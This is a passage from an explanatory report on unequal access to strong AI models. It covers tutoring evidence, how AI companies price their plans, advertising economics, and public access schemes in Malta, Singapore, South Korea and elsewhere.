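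Getting students to use a tutor may help more than upgrading it. Students tutored by Gemma gained 5.3 points more than students with no tutoring, and those tutored by GPT-5.5 Pro gained 7.9 points more. If these estimates are exactly right, a school where everyone uses Gemma would gain an average of 5.3 points, while a school where only half the students use GPT-5.5 Pro would gain about 4. The second school would gain more only if more than two thirds of its students used the tutor. In Tennessee, where the AI tutor was free and one click away, most students ignored it most of the time.

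Northcutt and colleagues compared models rather than subscriptions, which also differ in limits and features. The hour-long sessions averaged roughly 80 messages from student and tutor combined, which would once have exceeded ChatGPT's free limit. Free text chats are now unlimited, so a student could complete a session without paying. The researchers had instructed each model to act as a tutor, so a student working alone would need to ask ChatGPT to teach them.

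The results may not apply to younger or less motivated students. Participants received $50 for completing a session, and the researchers excluded those who barely took part. The trial measured only immediate gains and had no group that practised GRE problems without the tutor, so some of the benefit may have come from practice rather than the tutor. It also ended before Astra and Fable 5.1 came out. A stronger model might help more with graduate-level mathematics than with an exam that requires only high-school algebra.

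### When a paid plan buys better grades

A paid plan could still give a student an advantage in take-home work. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment in which US college students who mainly had AI draft their essays produced better essays, but lost that advantage when they later wrote one without AI. If a stronger model raises the quality further, a student who can afford it could get a better grade without knowing more. When students compete for a limited number of scholarships or university places, that better grade could put others at a disadvantage.

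The size of the advantage depends on how the school marks its students. Suppose a paid plan adds 5 marks to a student's coursework but, because they practise less, takes 3 marks off their supervised exam. If coursework counts for 60% of the grade, the overall change is

0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 3 = **+1.8 marks**.

The student on the paid plan gets a better grade than a classmate on the free plan who learned more. If the exam counts for 70%, however, gaining 5 marks in coursework and losing 3 in the exam changes the overall grade by 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 3, or −0.6 marks. A school that can't afford better AI for its students can therefore still protect them by giving more weight to supervised exams, although students who do their best work in long projects would lose out.

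## Which pricing choices by companies widen access?

Free plans, low prices and phone bundles have given many more people an AI assistant. Most of these offers provide a weaker model, or a stronger one for a limited time. Advertising now helps pay for free use, but it brings in too little per person to fund much strong reasoning. People who only occasionally need a strong model might gain more from buying one answer at a time, but companies make this unnecessarily hard.

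### What will stay free?

The free plan reaches far more people than any discount. ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users in August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Michigan Public reported that ChatGPT had about 50 million subscribers in June, roughly one for every twenty weekly users. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, thinks the number of subscribers could quadruple, which would still leave about four in five users not paying.

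Turley expects OpenAI to keep offering a free version of ChatGPT, but doesn't promise a free version of whatever replaces it. He imagines an agent that works like a personal assistant and looks for ways to help while its user is away from the screen. Such an agent could cost so much to run that only subscribers get it.

That would leave free users without the kind of AI for which, judging by Project Deal, the choice of model matters most. A tenant with free chat could still write a good letter to the landlord, but might have to bargain alone against the landlord's AI agent.

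### ChatGPT Go and regional prices

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go in India in August 2025 at ₹399 a month, or about $4.50. A year at that price costs 2.7% of a $2,000 annual income, compared with 4.8% at the US price of $8 a month. TelecomTalk reports that paying ChatGPT subscribers in India more than doubled in the first month. By January 2026, Go had reached 170 more countries and become the company's fastest-growing plan, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026).

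The doubling suggests that price had kept many Indian users from subscribing, but the number of subscribers may have been low to begin with. Outlook Respawn's *OpenAI to offer free one year ChatGPT Go plan in India* reports more than 29 million downloads of the ChatGPT app in India in the 90 days before August 2025. In-app purchases over the same period came to about $3.6 million, or 12 cents per download.

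Go subscribers mainly got more use of a light model. In January, the plan included unlimited messages to GPT-5.2 Instant, while OpenAI listed its reasoning model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, under the $20 Plus plan. Free text chats later became unlimited too, which removed Go's advantage in message limits. A student in Mumbai who pays ₹399 for Go today chats with the same model as a classmate on the free plan.

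Google didn't discount its stronger plan in the same way. Bordoloi (2025), in *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft*, values 18 months of Google AI Pro in India at ₹35,100. That is ₹1,950 a month (about $22), slightly more than the US list price of $19.99 before tax.

### Free years in India

Three companies gave Indians a paid plan for a year or more.

| Plan | Who could get it | Free period | When sign-ups opened | Usual price |
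|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Pro | Customers of the phone company Airtel | 12 months | July 2025 | About $200 a year |
| ChatGPT Go | Users in India, including existing subscribers | 12 months | November 2025 | ₹399 a month |
| Google AI Pro | Some customers of the phone company Jio | 18 months | Autumn 2025 | ₹1,950 a month |

The Google offer widened access to strong reasoning the most, because AI Pro is a $20-level plan and now includes Neon, the middle model in Google's range. The free year of Go was open to more people but gave them a lighter model.

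Perplexity's offer has the best-documented results. Begeek's *En Inde, le pari fou de Perplexity commence enfin à payer* (2026) reports estimates from the app trackers Sensor Tower and Appfigures. Indians downloaded Perplexity about 11,200 times a day before the offer and nearly 223,000 times a day in its first week. Downloads of ChatGPT and Claude stayed roughly level, so a general rise in interest in AI doesn't explain the jump.

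Even so, most people eligible for the free plan didn't take it. Airtel had 360 million customers, and the app had 56 million downloads in the seven months before sign-ups closed in January 2026. Even if every download came from an Airtel customer, fewer than one in six customers downloaded it. Monthly users peaked at 22 million in October 2025.

In July 2026, Perplexity still had about 14 million monthly users in India, more than five times its average before the free-year offer. Most of them probably still had free access, because the first free years ended only in mid-July and downloads had peaked the previous September and October. It is therefore too early to tell whether people stay once they have to pay.

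Appfigures estimates that Perplexity's net monthly revenue from its mobile app in India rose from only $70,000 in December 2025 to $156,000 in July 2026. If each subscriber paid about $17 a month and app stores kept 30%, the July revenue would have come from about 13,000 people, or fewer than one in a thousand monthly users. This doesn't count people who paid on Perplexity's website. Daily revenue rose by 9% in the weeks after the first free one-year subscriptions ended, but the subscriptions renewed automatically, so some of those payments may have come from people who forgot to cancel.

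The first free years of Go ended in November 2026, and Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026) warns that they renew at ₹399 a month unless the user cancels. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how many people went on to pay. *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that some users who tried to cancel were offered three months at ₹99 a month after they gave price as their reason for leaving and Gemini as their alternative. OpenAI hasn't explained the offer, but a 75% discount would make sense if many people who had used Go for a year didn't think it was worth ₹399.

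### Bundles with phone service

Bundles can reach people who would never have looked for an AI subscription, because the offer comes from a company they already pay. By July 2025, Perplexity had deals with more than 25 phone companies worldwide, according to BusinessGhana's *Perplexity sees India as a shortcut in its race against OpenAI*. Greg Portell of the consulting firm Kearney told Michigan Public that AI could also come with internet service or Amazon Prime, since Americans are tired of signing up for new subscriptions.

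But access then depends on which phone company someone uses and how long the deal lasts. Airtel's deal was exclusive, so no other Indian phone company could offer Perplexity to its customers. When the deal ended, Airtel offered the design app Adobe Express instead, according to Voice&Data's *Airtel wraps up Perplexity Pro deal, rolls out new benefit*. Jio stopped offering free Google AI Pro to new users in November 2026, according to Chouhan's *Jio Discontinues Free Google AI Pro Subscription for New Users* (2026). The earliest Jio subscriptions should run out around April 2027, and their users will then have to pay nearly five times the price of Go to keep the stronger model.

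### How much reasoning can advertising pay for?

OpenAI began showing adverts to adults on the Free and Go plans in the United States in February 2026. More than 90% of weekly users were on those plans, according to Neowin's *OpenAI starts testing ads in ChatGPT in the U.S*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads To India* (2026) reports that the adverts reached India in August, so people there saw them before their free year of Go ended.

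Advertising revenue has grown quickly. OpenAI put it at an annualised $1 billion at the end of August. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the rate was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, a level that may not last. These figures suggest total advertising revenue of around $1 billion for 2026, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that OpenAI had told investors to expect $2.5 billion.

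At the $2 billion rate, adverts bring in about $2 a year for each weekly user. At API prices, a task in Artificial Analysis's low-effort tests cost $0.01 with Luna and $0.46 with Astra, so $2 would pay for 200 tasks a year with Luna but only four with Astra. OpenAI's own costs are probably lower, and an ordinary question takes less work than a test task, but the roughly 46-fold price difference explains why a company would fund the light model with adverts and charge for the strong one.

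Advertising might pay for more in future. OpenAI projects $100 billion in advertising revenue and 2.75 billion weekly users in 2030, or about $36 per user. That would cover 79 of the same Astra tasks at today's prices, and many more if prices keep falling.

### Who gains and who loses from adverts?

People who never see an advert can still lose from advertising, because it changes the other plans on offer. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, show how in a model of a single AI company that chooses the quality, advertising and price of every plan. People differ only in how much they value quality, a number θ between 0 and 1. A person's benefit from a plan is

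θ × q × (1 − δ × a) − price,

where q is the quality the company supplies, a is the amount of advertising from 0 to 1, and δ is the share of quality lost at the maximum amount. Quality might fall because a sponsor influences a recommendation, or because users trust the answer less or hold back private details the assistant needs.

The company spends q²/2 on quality and earns

λ × q × a + r × (a − a²/2)

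from adverts. The first part grows with quality, since a model that understands someone's needs can also match adverts to them better. Adverts therefore give the company a reason to improve plans for people who would pay little or nothing.

The table applies these formulas to one of the paper's examples, with θ spread evenly, δ = 0.6, λ = 0.2 and r = 0.15. It lists people in increasing order of how much they value quality.

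| Share of people | Subscriptions only | With advertising | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 25% | No useful service | No useful service | No change |
| Next 25% | No useful service | Light service with the most adverts | Gain |
| Next 17% | Service without adverts | Better service or a lower price, with the most adverts | Gain |
| Next 18% | Service without adverts | Worse service with some adverts | Lose |
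| Last 15% | Best service without adverts | Same service at a higher price | Lose |

A quarter of people get useful service for the first time, but not strong reasoning. The best plan any of them chooses has a fifth of the quality supplied to the keenest buyer, and adverts reduce that by 60%.

Subscribers at the top lose because the cheaper plans get worse, which gives them less reason to switch and lets the company charge them more. In this example, the buyer willing to pay most pays 5% more for the same service, as if a $200 plan went up to $210. The total benefit to consumers, after subtracting what they pay, falls by about 17%, even though more people are served. Banning adverts would reverse that fall, but a quarter of people would lose their service.

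With other numbers, consumers do best when adverts are limited but not banned. In an example from Ji and colleagues with δ = 0.9, λ = 0.5 and r = 0.18, adverts badly damage answers but are worth much more beside good ones. Total consumer benefit is 0.032 with no limit, 0.042 with a ban and 0.049 with a limit at 78% of the maximum. A moderate limit makes the cheap plans more useful, which also forces the company to give premium subscribers a better deal. In this example, a somewhat tighter limit cuts the revenue that pays for cheap plans, so the company makes them worse.

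Slightly lowering the limit on advertising can also reduce the total benefit to consumers. This happens whenever some people get no useful service, as in the table. The right limit therefore depends on how much adverts harm answers and how much advertisers pay for quality, both of which Ji and colleagues assume rather than measure.

The predicted price rise depends most on the assumption of a single seller. In practice, a ChatGPT Pro subscriber who had to pay more could switch to Claude or Gemini. OpenAI hasn't raised the list price of Plus or its original Pro plan, though it could have made them worse value by changing their allowances. The model also assumes that the company sticks to its published plans and would stay in business without adverts. If adverts kept it from closing, subscribers could gain from them too.

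### Do adverts change answers or trust?

OpenAI says that it labels adverts, keeps them separate from answers and doesn't let them influence what ChatGPT writes. It also says its measures of trust have "remained strong" as adverts spread, but its August announcement gives no figures. There is more independent evidence on how adverts affect trust than on how they affect answers. Ji and colleagues describe an experiment by Qin and colleagues (2026) in which users who had asked about a product trusted the AI less when that product was labelled as an advert, because the AI seemed less neutral.

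Labels don't always work, either. Tang and colleagues (2025) found that people could miss sponsored recommendations in a chatbot's answer even when the chatbot disclosed them. In a survey of 1,000 US users of AI assistants, 27% said adverts would make them less willing to use personalisation. None of these studies compared ChatGPT's answers before and after adverts arrived, so they can't confirm or disprove OpenAI's claim.

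OpenAI doesn't show adverts in India beside sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics, according to *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* (Gupta, 2026). That removes one conflict of interest for patients. Legal problems aren't among the named examples, so a tenant asking about an eviction might see an advert for a loan.

Free ChatGPT users can turn off adverts in return for fewer daily messages, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*. Many people may prefer to keep them. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) found that people liked an advertising-supported plan as a compromise between a basic free plan and an expensive subscription, though intrusive adverts made them less engaged. But that study's advertising-supported plan offered the latest service and only its basic plan had an older model, whereas free ChatGPT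 users get adverts and the light model together.

### Paying for one answer

Pay-as-you-go credits suit people who rarely need a strong model. A short question to Fable 5.2 can cost about 42 cents at API prices, so a user would have to ask about 48 of them in a month to spend $20.

But a tenant on Claude's free plan would have to subscribe for $20 or learn to use the API. If free users could buy credits in the ordinary app, the price of one strong answer would fall from more than $20 to less than $1. Unlike Go, these credits would widen access to strong reasoning. No published trial seems to show how many people would buy them, and people who have no money to spare or can't pay online would still miss out.

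Charging everyone by use would have the opposite effect on heavy users. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested that companies could sell AI like electricity, Michigan Public reports. Willison's month of programming on a $100 Claude plan would have cost about $1,200 at API prices. People with less money might also stop asking follow-up questions if each one added to the bill. A tenant who saved 42 cents that way could miss a defence worth a month's rent. Credits are safer as an addition to free and flat-fee plans, with a spending limit that the user sets.

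### Are users told when they get a weaker model?

People can decide whether to pay for a better answer only if they know which model they are using. Before free text chats became unlimited, ChatGPT notified users when they reached the limit for its default model. A subscriber told Michigan Public that she remembered a small message that read "Your time has run out". As she recalled it, the message didn't mention that a weaker model would answer next.

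Such notices may not be enough. In the Ipsos survey, a quarter of weekly AI users weren't sure whether an assistant had ever moved them to a weaker or slower version. Users may also be unable to tell from the answers, as Project Deal and the laypeople's ratings of medical replies suggest.

A message about a limit doesn't help when a company changes the plan itself, as OpenAI did when it moved free users to Luna. OpenAI's help pages list the current model, but a person mid-chat has little reason to check them, and it isn't clear how many users saw a notice in the app. Showing the model and thinking level beside each answer would cost almost nothing. A tenant who saw that the light model had answered without much reasoning could then press Think before relying on the answer.

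## Which public measures widen access?

Of the public measures for widening access, training and support have the strongest evidence, because researchers have tested them with people who already had paid AI tools. Malta and Singapore give away premium accounts, and South Korea plans to open a free national AI service on 15 December 2026. These schemes could reach far more people, but none seems to have published results on whether recipients get better answers or would have paid for AI anyway.

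The table lists the best-tested measures first and the untried ones last. School licences work like the premium accounts in the second row, except that teachers decide how students use them.

| Measure | How it works | Cost | Who gains most | Main failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on support | Coaches help people use AI in their own work | Staff time | People with access but little practice | A short course replaces real practice | Trials with AI |
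| Premium accounts | Government buys subscriptions | Up to $240 a person a year | People confident enough to sign up | Money goes to people who would have paid or who never use AI | Early sign-up figures |
| Vouchers | People choose which AI service to spend public money on | Value of the vouchers | People who know what they need | Same as premium accounts | Analogy with internet subsidies |
| Public computing | Researchers and small firms get free or cheap computing | Chips, power and staff | Organisations with engineers | Little reaches ordinary users | Analogy with rural electrification |
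| National AI service | Government supplies chips to companies that run a free assistant | Chips and running costs | People who don't yet use AI | Answers are no better than free private ones | None until it opens |
| Public open models | Government pays to train a model anyone can run | Millions to billions of dollars | Developers and speakers of neglected languages | The model falls behind | Untested as a way to widen access |
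| Duty to offer a baseline | Law makes AI companies give everyone some strong reasoning | Companies pay | Free users with occasional hard questions | The standard goes out of date | Proposal |
| Non-discrimination rules | Websites have to accept their users' AI agents | Websites pay | People who rely on agents | People with better agents gain more | Proposal |

### Support in using AI

In Chien and Kim's trial, extra support raised the share of legal aid staff who reported positive effects from 62% to 88%. This gives a rough idea of how much support is worth buying. If a government bought people a $240 yearly plan and 62% benefited, it would spend $387 for each person who did. If support raised that share to 88%, the government could spend up to

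$240 × 0.88 / 0.62 − $240 = **$101**

on support for each person without paying more per person who benefits. The real figure could be much lower for the general public, since legal aid staff have plenty of work that suits AI and they rated their own results. Penda's clinics point the same way, because treatment errors fell much further after the network began coaching its clinical officers.

Most public training is less intensive. The US Labor Department published a national AI literacy framework in February 2026, and in June OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon helped raise $500 million for a retraining initiative. Axios doubts that basic literacy can do much to close the gap, because heavy users have spent hundreds of hours learning by trial and error. For example, a tenant who has taken a course on what AI can and can't do could still forget to tell the model what date an eviction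 notice arrived.

### Premium accounts in Malta, Singapore and Malaysia

Malta has gone furthest in buying accounts. Since May 2026, residents who take a course developed by the University of Malta have been able to get a free year of ChatGPT Plus afterwards (OpenAI, 2026). The scheme is open to anyone aged 14 or over, and The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026) reports that people can choose Microsoft 365 Personal instead.

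In the first seven weeks, more than 29,000 people started and 15,839 finished. By early November about 50,000 had applied and 32,000 had finished, according to Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*. NDTV puts Malta's population at about 574,250, so roughly one resident in eighteen had earned an account. About half of those who finished did so in the first seven weeks, which suggests that the keenest people signed up first and later sign-ups will be harder to get.

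Malta's government has refused to publish its contract with OpenAI, citing commercially sensitive information. At list price, 32,000 one-year Plus subscriptions would cost $7.7 million, but Malta may have paid much less. The published figures also don't show how many recipients already had a subscription or how much recipients use the new one.

Singapore's offer is shorter. Singapore Budget's *Harnessing AI As A Strategic Advantage* promises six free months of premium AI tools to adult citizens who attend an approved course ending on or after 16 September 2026. Singapore's Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on Complimentary Subscription to Premium AI Tools* (2026) says that the government will track take-up, patterns of use, and whether people stay engaged after the free period, and may also survey their confidence in using AI at work. The results could show whether people form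 a habit, but the ministry doesn't mention measuring how many recipients would have paid for the tools anyway.

Malaysia has offered free AI subscriptions to 100,000 people aged 18 to 30, according to The Star's *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM* (2026). If more people apply, the government could choose recipients by lottery and later evaluate the scheme by comparing applicants who won a subscription with those who didn't.

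The United Kingdom briefly considered a much larger measure. Mitchell (2025) relays a Guardian report that Sam Altman and the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, discussed giving all UK residents ChatGPT Plus for up to £2 billion. Kyle reportedly never took the idea seriously, and Il Sole 24 Ore's *ChatGPT Plus for all* adds that the government thought it too expensive. £2 billion is about £29 for each of the UK's roughly 69 million people, less than the list price of two months of Plus. The government and OpenAI signed a different agreement, which OpenAI describes as covering AI adoption, infrastructure and the exchange of technical information.

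### What would a million subscriptions buy?

A $20 monthly plan for 1 million people costs $240 million a year at list price. Some of that money replaces what people would have spent themselves, and some pays for accounts that nobody opens. The cost per new regular user is therefore

$240 / (share who would not have paid × share of those people who use the plan regularly).

The table shows how quickly low use raises the cost.

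| Would not otherwise have paid | All of them use it | Half use it | A fifth use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2,400 | $4,800 | $12,000 |
| 50% | $480 | $960 | $2,400 |
| 90% | $267 | $533 | $1,333 |

A measure that improves one of these shares can worsen the other. Only about 3% of Bank of America's household customers pay for AI, so accounts given to random Americans would rarely replace a subscription, but many recipients would ignore them. If 97% would not have paid and a fifth of those people used the plan, each new regular user would cost $1,237. Requiring a course, as Malta does, attracts more motivated people. If 70% of them would not have paid and four fifths of that group used the plan, the cost would fall to $429. The course may also put off people who lack confidence with computers, who may need the help most.

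The government can avoid much of this waste by paying only for accounts in use. Suppose 100,000 of the million recipients would have paid anyway and all use their accounts, while 180,000 of the other 900,000 use theirs. The bill then falls from $240 million to $67 million, and the cost per new regular user falls from $1,333 to $373.

Governments can also negotiate prices below list. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* describes a deal that gives US public bodies half-price usage and waives the licence fee, normally $15 per user a month. The deal covers government employees, not the public, but it shows that governments would probably pay less than $240.

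A new subscriber may already have been using AI, though. In ChatGPT, the government would be paying for the upgrade from Luna, which is free, to Sol. That upgrade matters for a difficult medical question but may make little difference to a simple letter. The subscriber may also already have had access through a school or employer.

The length of the contract matters too. If prices keep falling as fast as Gundlach and colleagues found, performance that costs $240 this year will cost $24 to $48 next year, so a government that fixed the price of one model for three years would overpay for most of that time. The government could avoid this by buying a plan whose model improves over time, but the company could also move subscribers to a weaker model, as OpenAI did with free users. A contract therefore needs to set a minimum standard of performance as well as a price.

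### Vouchers and the lesson of internet subsidies

Vouchers let people choose their AI service and switch if another company offers a better model. Sharp and colleagues warn that universal access through one provider could lock users in and weaken competition, and vouchers reduce that risk. Nobody seems to have tested AI vouchers, so the closest evidence comes from internet subsidies.

The US Affordable Connectivity Program took up to $30 a month off a low-income household's internet bill, or more on tribal lands. It reached about 23 million households before its money ran out in 2024. In a survey by the Federal Communications Commission, which ran the programme, 68% of recipients said they had previously had inconsistent internet service or none at all. The other 32% already had steady service, so the subsidy mainly lowered their existing bills.

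If 68% of the people in the budget example would not have paid and all of them used their plan, the cost would be $353 for each of them. The analogy is still optimistic, because the 68% includes people who already had some service. Those households gained from a more reliable connection, and a lower bill helps a poor family, but neither benefit counts as reaching someone new.

AI subscriptions are a weaker target for subsidies than home internet, partly because people without ChatGPT Plus can still use the free plan. The quality of that plan can change within months, so a subsidy designed around today's gap between free and paid plans may soon be too generous or too small. Skill also matters more with AI, because people who have the right model can still ask it the wrong question.

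Vouchers for single answers would reach more people than vouchers for subscriptions. A short question to Fable 5.2 costs about 42 cents, so $240 million would buy ten answers each for 57 million people. A tenant could save their answers for questions about an eviction notice. If the government paid only for answers given, unused vouchers would cost it almost nothing. But the tenant would have to recognise which questions needed a stronger model, and many people on paid plans rarely used reasoning when they had to select it themselves.

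### South Korea's free national service

South Korea's programme aims to reduce reliance on foreign AI and narrow the digital divide (Koh, 2026, *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year*). It is meant to provide a general chatbot with no fees or usage limits, and an agent that helps people find and apply for public services. Teams led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao have built the services (The Korea Herald, 2026, *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15*). The programme runs until 2030 (Stan, 2026, *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access*).

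*Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts* (Nam, 2026) reports that people will be able to make requests by phone call and text message as well as through messaging apps. Phone and text access could help an older person who has never opened ChatGPT more than a stronger model would. Asharq Al-Awsat's *South Korea Promises Free Homegrown AI Chatbot This Year* (2026) reports that about half the population used generative AI in February, which leaves many potential new users. Most existing users were using ChatGPT, so the service may add little for them.

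The service's computing power limits how much reasoning it can provide. The government planned to give each operator 256 Nvidia B200 chips and require matching investment. *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions* (Nam, 2026) reports that 256 chips could serve about 18.4 million people a day if each person asked four questions and got 500-token answers from a medium-sized model. Three operators could serve about 55 million, more than the whole population.

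Reasoning changes this calculation. If each answer took 10,000 tokens, the same chips could serve only

55 million × 500 / 10,000 = **2.8 million people**,

or about one resident in eighteen. Few people need four long answers a day, and if only one question in twenty took that much reasoning, the chips could serve about 28 million. The larger Korean models, some with more than 500 billion parameters, would serve fewer. An unlimited service may therefore have to use small models or short reasoning for most questions, just as free private plans do.

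The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, has said the technology will be almost 90% as good as some foreign companies' paid services, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026). In that article, Bae cites no test to support the figure. For comparison, Luna's score on one version of the Intelligence Index was 85% of Astra's. A service 90% as good as a paid plan could be roughly equivalent to what free ChatGPT users already have.

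The two aims may also conflict. At least half of the models in the service must be developed domestically, and 30% of usage must go to domestic models from companies other than the operator. These rules support Korean developers and protect users if a foreign company raises its prices or withdraws a model, as Anthropic had to do with Fable in June. But they may give users a weaker model than the operator could have bought abroad.

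Whether the service stays unlimited could depend on running costs, especially once agents start doing longer jobs. The government plans to help with chip and operating costs from 2027. President Lee Jae-myung has also suggested paying people a "data dividend" for sharing records of how they use AI. A poor tenant would have more reason than a rich one to accept the money, and might share private legal or medical questions to get it.

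Haggard (2026), in *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI*, argues that a government can provide access by its own decisions, because it can choose operators, supply chips and open the service. But South Korea still has to build the capacity to evaluate how AI affects hiring, credit and public services, so it may know how many people use the service long before anyone knows whether they are better off.

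### Public computing and open models

Public computing programmes help people who build or run AI systems. The US National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024, offers researchers computing, data and models. A university team could use such a programme to test whether a free model gives tenants sound advice. That research would help tenants indirectly, but a tenant who needs an answer this week can't get one from the programme.

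Rural electrification is the usual analogy for this kind of investment. In 1930, nearly 90% of urban homes in the United States had electricity but only about 10% of farms did, because private utilities had little reason to run lines to scattered customers. The federal government then lent money to cooperatives that built the lines. *Flip the Switch* (Kitchens and Fishback, 2015) found that the number of electrified farm homes doubled within five years. The loans raised crop output but had much smaller effects outside farming.

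The analogy with power lines works best for what people need in order to use a model. A rural clinic may need a better internet connection, electronic records and a technician, which private companies may not find worth supplying. The analogy works less well for the models themselves, because a company can serve another user in a remote village without building a line to the house. A power line also stays useful for decades, while a chip bought this year will soon be slow compared with newer ones.

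Small firms often need money and expertise more than computing power. Singapore pays up to 50% of the cost of approved software, including AI tools, for eligible local firms. Companies there can also deduct four times their qualifying AI spending from taxable income, on up to S$50,000 a year for two years. At the 17% corporate tax rate, a firm that spent S$50,000 in a year could save S$34,000 in tax, compared with S$8,500 from an ordinary deduction. The deduction is most valuable to firms with taxable profits, while the grant can also help struggling firms. Under either measure, a firm may still buy a tool that its staff won't use.

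Public money can also pay for open models, such as Apertus, which Swiss public institutions released in 2025. But Sharp and colleagues point out that people still need computing power, engineers and expertise to use a released model, which favours organisations with money.

The cost of a public model depends on how good it has to be. If Matsuoka's forecasts for 2030 are right, few governments will be able to afford to train a frontier model, but many could spend the roughly $5 million needed to copy the previous generation's abilities. Private companies already release open-weight models only months behind the frontier, so a public model would have to offer something those models lack, such as good answers in a neglected language or about local law. Otherwise the government could spend less by hosting a private company's open model.

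### Duties to serve everyone

Governments could instead make companies provide a minimum service. Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that everyone is entitled to an AI agent good enough to help them pursue their own goals, even if other people have better ones. The idea draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that justice should focus on goods that people need whatever they want from life. Sharp and colleagues leave open how good the agent should be and whether the government should provide it or subsidise private services. Malta and South Korea are now trying these two approaches with AI assistants, although neither programme began as an experiment.

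A legal duty could be affordable, though still expensive, if it covered only occasional use. If OpenAI had to give 900 million free and Go users one low-effort Astra task a month, at 46 cents each, the tasks would cost about $5 billion a year at API prices, or around $1.2 billion if OpenAI's own costs are a quarter of that. Both figures assume that everyone uses every task, which many people wouldn't. ChatGPT's advertising was earning at a rate of $2 billion a year before the holiday season.

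The harder problem is writing a standard that lasts. A law requiring free plans to include GPT-4 would have seemed generous in 2023 but would be nearly worthless now. A regulator could instead require each company's free plan to match the best model it sold a year earlier. Scores on Epoch AI's index have been rising by about 14 points a year, so even that rule would allow a considerable gap between free and paid plans. A company could also technically comply while making free users wait for hours, unless the regulator set minimum speeds and usage allowances.

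Non-discrimination rules would limit when websites can block AI agents. A tenant's agent can't compare rents, for example, if listing websites block it. Pattison and colleagues propose that anyone entitled to use a website should normally be able to send an authorised agent instead. The agent would identify itself and its purpose, and the website would disclose its rules and block agents only to prevent concrete harm, using the least restrictive means. US law gives websites much more freedom to block agents. Pattison and colleagues see a standard emerging in a case between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, under which an agent needs permission from both the user and the website.

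The rule would cost the government little, but websites would have to handle more traffic and distinguish a real user's agent from a fraudster's. It would help people on free plans only if those plans include agents, and Turley hasn't promised that the next version of ChatGPT will be free. The rule would also let the landlord's agent use the same websites. If the landlord's agent is stronger than the tenant's, the landlord could find better tenants or set higher rents faster than the tenant can find a cheaper flat.
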